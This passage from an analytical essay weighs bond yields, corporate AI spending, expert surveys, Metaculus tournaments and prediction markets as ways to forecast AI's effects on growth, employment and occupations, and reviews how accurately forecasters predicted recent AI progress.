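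PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. The lower premium is consistent with either safer debt or a greater desire to save. Only about half of the fall, then, came from lower expectations of future short-term interest rates.

#### Open and closed models

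The pattern looks different when the sample includes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 24 closed and 23 open releases. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points in the 15 trading days on either side of closed releases and rose by about 0.1 around open ones. The average effect across all 47 releases was close to zero.

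Investors may expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open models to spread the gains more widely. That would fit the idea that yields depend on who benefits. But Björkegren found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, and the rise in yields around open releases was not significant in some of his tests. His closed models also largely overlap with Andrews and Farboodi's, so the fall in yields he found does not independently confirm theirs. With so few releases, the dates may have coincided with other news.

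### What can we infer from spending and share prices?

Companies also reveal their expectations through their investments. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, and ask how productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

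They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so $155 billion a year was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. The companies are on course to spend $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027, which is enough to replace worn-out equipment and expand the stock about 2.7 times. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so the companies must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen by the same factor.

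Because the AI sector started at only about 3% of the economy, a gain of that size would add about 5% to US GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also describe futures in which AI adds 20% or 58%, but the spending figures support only the 5% gain. The larger gains depend on one or two further leaps in productivity. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a leap in each of two years, which they chose to represent maximum uncertainty.

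Even that could be too high. The companies may be wrong, as telecoms firms were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each may also be building for a market that only one of them can win. But a company that expects to keep a monopoly might build less than its productivity forecast would justify.

Wachter and Wachter also use share prices to estimate long-run growth. In May 2026, the 30-year real yield was 2.7%. Adding an assumed 5% for the extra return investors want for holding shares gives a required return of roughly 8%. Dividends provided about 1%, so investors must expect them to grow by about 7% a year. This result depends heavily on the assumed 5%. If investors wanted only 3% extra, the implied growth would be about 4.6%. Companies also return money by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits.

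In their model, much of this growth could fail to show up in bond yields. If AI is assumed to dominate the economy already and risk aversion is set at 3, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Investors expect to be richer but are less certain how rich, so they still want safe assets. The extra return on shares rises by about three percentage points.

Share prices were also less informative than bonds around the model releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved much compared with other dates. This fits Chow and colleagues' argument that faster growth could move share prices either way.

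### Bonds or dedicated contracts?

Bonds avoid several weaknesses of event contracts. The Treasury market is one of the most liquid in the world, while Kalshi's unemployment contracts are thinly traded. Bondholders earn interest, so they don't need an extra reward for waiting. Nobody has to decide whether an AI system has passed a test before a bond can pay out.

Bond yields are hard to interpret because they also depend on central bank policy, government borrowing and the ageing of the population. A 20% chance of explosive growth should add about three-quarters of a percentage point to the 30-year real yield. Estimates of the natural rate of interest have risen by more than that since 2020, and economists still disagree about why. Investors could therefore start or stop believing in such a chance without anyone being able to tell from yields alone.

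Yields also give only a rough idea of timing. If the jump in growth in the earlier example came after ten years instead of immediately, the 10-year yield would stay at 3.0% and the 30-year yield would still be about 3.8%. An observer could infer that investors expected something to happen between 10 and 30 years from now, but couldn't tell which year they expected it or whether they expected a boom or a disaster.

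A student choosing between accountancy and nursing would learn almost nothing from either yield. She needs a contract on employment in those occupations, even if few people trade it. Dedicated contracts could also help economists interpret bond yields. If real yields rose along with the price of Kalshi's contract on productivity growth above 2.5%, faster expected growth would be a likely cause. If only yields rose, government borrowing or central bank policy would be more plausible.

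## Do markets forecast better than surveys and tournaments?

Anyone who can't get an answer from bond yields could instead look up well-informed people's forecasts. Surveys and forecasting tournaments already cover growth, employment and particular occupations, and they cost much less than a subsidised market.

### A survey with three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough survey so far. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests).

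Everyone forecast how they expected the US economy to develop, and then how it would develop under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

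On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts, with the two AI groups combined.

| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | ...in the rapid scenario | Labour force participation, 2050 | ...in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
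| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists also expected 2.5% growth for 2025–29, while most official and private forecasts are close to 2%. Even in the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast was below the 4.1% the US averaged from 1951 to 1973. But they were much less sure about that scenario. Their combined forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation in that scenario would be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

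Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by comparing labor force participation in the rapid and slow scenarios, but they acknowledge that the scenarios may differ in other ways. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey. Reweighting the economists' responses to match the experience and location of those invited made little difference.

### What do economists disagree about?

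Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 45%. Their forecasts are 2.1% and 2.9%, and the difference comes entirely from their views on AI. Now suppose both put the chance at 20% and still expect 2% growth without rapid progress, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 7%. Their forecasts are 2.2% and 3.0%, and the difference comes from their views on how rapid progress would affect the economy.

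To find out which disagreement matters more, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions and split the total variance into four parts:

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
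| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth, disagreement about the economy contributes about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about AI progress, and for participation, about 200 times as much. This contradicts an earlier argument by Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

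The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress can appear to disagree about the economy. This probably accounts for only about two of the 16 points, because the economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 are close, at 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that economists may also have interpreted the same scenario differently, though the written explanations suggest that most read it similarly.

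A sponsor who wants to narrow the disagreement among economists should put most of her money into contracts on participation, productivity and occupations, including conditional ones. Even if these economists could learn for certain from a capability contract whether progress would be rapid, the variance of their growth forecasts would fall by only about 5% on average.

But this advice depends on the economists being roughly right about the size of AI's effect. The variance that disagreement about AI progress adds to growth forecasts is proportional to the square of the difference in growth between scenarios, which the economists put at about one percentage point. Among people who expect a difference of ten points, the same disagreement would add a hundred times as much variance. Capability contracts are therefore very useful to someone deciding whether to bet on 15% growth.

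### The Metaculus tournament

Participants in Metaculus's tournament on labour automation can change their forecasts at any time and receive a score when a question settles. Of the $35,000 prize pool, $30,000 is for accuracy. That is about $320 for each of the tournament's 90 or so forecasts, split among everyone who did well. Five paid professionals, each with a record of at least 75 scored questions, also forecast and must explain their reasoning. Metaculus publishes the median forecast, with more weight on recent ones.

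Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gave these forecasts on 5 December 2026, as changes in US employment since 2025:

| Group | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half of the 2035 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
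| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |

This table would be more useful to a student choosing between nursing and accountancy than any current price on Kalshi. However, its ranges are wide, and each 2035 forecast comes from only about 50 or 60 people.

Forecasts for the most threatened occupations have become less pessimistic. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that first-round forecasters expected these occupations to shrink by 17.2% by 2035. The average forecast for the three hardest-hit groups is now a fall of 9.6%. Forecasters may have changed their minds, or different people may have joined. A change in a market price is ambiguous in the same way, since prices also move when new traders arrive.

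The median forecast is that total employment will rise 0.7% by 2035 if AI stops improving on benchmarks, about three percentage points above the main forecast. This gap is only a rough guide to the effect of further AI progress, because a world where AI stalls may differ in other ways and fewer people answered the conditional question. Metaculus also uses the official projection of about 3% growth over the decade as a baseline with little or no AI. Forecasters who expect only 0.7% after a stall may think today's AI will keep replacing workers as more firms adopt it, or they may be more pessimistic than the government about other influences on employment.

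### Comparing today's forecasts

Productivity is one of the few subjects on which we can compare all three methods. Kalshi's November prices implied a midpoint of about 2.2% a year for growth in output per hour between 2026 and 2031. The economists' median for the five years to 2030 was 2.0%. Metaculus forecasters expect productivity to be 15.4% higher in 2030 than in 2025, or 2.9% a year. The slight difference in periods doesn't explain the gap. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of growth above 2.5% a year at more than half, while Kalshi's traders priced it at 36 cents.

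The economists and the traders disagree much more about unemployment. The economists' median for 2030 was 5%, or 6% in the rapid scenario. Their pooled forecast had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which implies a 5% to 10% chance of a rate above 9%. In mid-2026, Kalshi's contract on unemployment passing 9% before 2030 cost 47 cents. The contract pays out if the rate is above 9% in even one month, so its price should be higher than the probability for a single date, but a gap this large probably has other causes too, such as traders paying extra for insurance. The economists may also have stayed too close to past rates, since the survey's website displayed historical data prominently.

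### Tests of markets against polls

None of these forecasts has settled, so the best evidence comparing the methods comes from geopolitical forecasting. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a play-money market or to polls in which they stated probabilities. Across 261 events over two years, the market was more accurate than a simple average of the polls.

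Polls beat markets once the people in them worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for being too close to 50%. Teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when a forecast of AI's economic effects would be most useful.

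The market in that test was an ordinary exchange, where traders trade only with each other. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used data from a later year of the same tournament, when the market had an automated market maker based on Hanson's logarithmic rule. The paper also compared large crowds with small groups of forecasters who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier year. The table gives the average Brier score over 136 questions, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2.

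| Method | Large crowd | Top forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls, weighted | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The polls did slightly better in both columns, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.13). On a yes/no question, always putting 71% on the right answer would score about the same as the market of top forecasters, and always putting 72% on it would match their polls. Choosing better forecasters improved scores by 21%, far more than changing the method did. But many of the top forecasters chose their own method, so only the comparison between the large crowds comes close to a random trial.

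Atanasov and colleagues also compared an automated market maker with an ordinary exchange in a randomized trial of more than 1,300 people. The market maker gave more accurate prices, especially on questions with few traders, which supports using one for contracts on obscure occupations.

We should be careful about applying these results to AI and jobs. Half of the questions lasted less than 82 days. The traders also used play money, so the experiments can't show whether risking real money would have improved their forecasts. Real money doesn't guarantee a large advantage. *Prediction Without Markets*, an older study, found that the Las Vegas betting market on professional football was only 1% more accurate than a poll of enthusiasts.

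### Who predicted AI progress best?

Forecasts of AI's capabilities have had time to settle, and many were badly wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, included his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
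| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
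| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open maths problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

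Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in another survey, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts on several other tests were fairly close, though one was 20 points too low. So the size of the error depends a lot on who answered and when.

Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd notes that most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, participants similarly underestimated progress on benchmarks and somewhat overestimated economic indicators, according to an older analysis on Open Philanthropy's website. These results fit the economists' view that firms take years to adopt new technology, but we would also see them if large effects were coming later.

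The people who did so well in Atanasov and colleagues' experiments had proved themselves on geopolitics, but Todd's results suggest that this skill didn't carry over to AI benchmarks. A sponsor should therefore choose participants partly by their record on AI and labour markets, rather than rely on top general forecasters.

Todd compares superforecasters, the public, AI researchers and company leaders, but nobody seems to have scored a market on the same questions from the same dates, so it is unclear whether a market would have done better. A market price would have risen as each new result came out, while a survey answer from 2025 stays fixed. That difference alone could make a market look better, even if its traders had been just as wrong at the start. Todd's own forecasts improved by the end of 2025, after he had seen that faster progress was continuing.

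### Money at risk or reasons on paper?

A market's main advantage is that anyone who thinks the forecast is wrong can profit by correcting it, without being invited. Karger and colleagues chose whom to invite, and they acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme views on AI. They paid experts $100 an hour regardless of what they predicted, plus small prizes for good explanations. Those experts had less reason to check their assumptions than a trader who puts $10,000 into a contract.

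Constant updating is less of an advantage for markets, because tournaments can provide it too. Even a survey can run every month, as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel does. In February 2026, that panel gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than the earlier survey had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same, so the newer results added little on the economy.

Surveys can record forecasters' reasons, which a market price such as 36 cents does not show. Economists who expected strong AI but ordinary growth most often said that firms would adopt it slowly and unevenly, and many pointed to the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity. An official who reads these reasons can tell that she should stop relying on the forecast if firms reorganise around AI within two or three years.

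Researchers can also ask survey respondents about any condition. If the economists are right about the chances of the rapid scenario, a contract that counts only in that scenario would refund traders about 86% of the time, so few people would bother to correct the price. A survey respondent can give the question as much thought as any other. But nobody can check a forecast for a scenario that doesn't happen, and a respondent paid by the hour loses nothing by answering carelessly.

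Surveys cost much less than markets. If each participant spent the average eight hours, Karger and colleagues paid about $160,000, including prizes, for forecasts of 15 economic outcomes, most of them for two dates and both with and without the scenarios. The same money would cover the maximum loss on only two contracts from an automated market maker with *b* = $100,000. AI forecasters could make both surveys and trading cheaper.

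### Using both

Asking traders for their own probability estimates may be the easiest way to improve a market's forecasts. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) studied people who both traded on geopolitical events and stated how likely they thought the events were. Combining these stated beliefs with the market prices gave significantly better forecasts than the prices alone, so the traders had information that their trades did not fully convey. An exchange could ask traders for a probability before each order, which would also help to identify trades made as hedges.

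A survey could also set the opening price of a subsidised contract. A quick poll of labour economists would cost far less than the nearly $20,000 that a badly chosen opening price can waste.

We can also combine a market's probabilities for each scenario with a survey's economic forecasts. For 2025–29, the economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the economists' own probabilities for the scenarios, these average about 2.5%. If capability contracts instead implied probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, the average would rise to about 2.8%. Using the market's probabilities would therefore raise the growth forecast by only 0.3 points, even though the probability of rapid progress would nearly triple.

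Sponsors could compare markets, surveys and tournaments at little extra cost by listing some of Metaculus's questions, word for word, on an exchange. They should record the market price, the median Metaculus forecast and the answers from a paid panel on the same dates, then score all three against the official figures when those come out. Questions about occupations in 2027 would give the first results in spring 2028.
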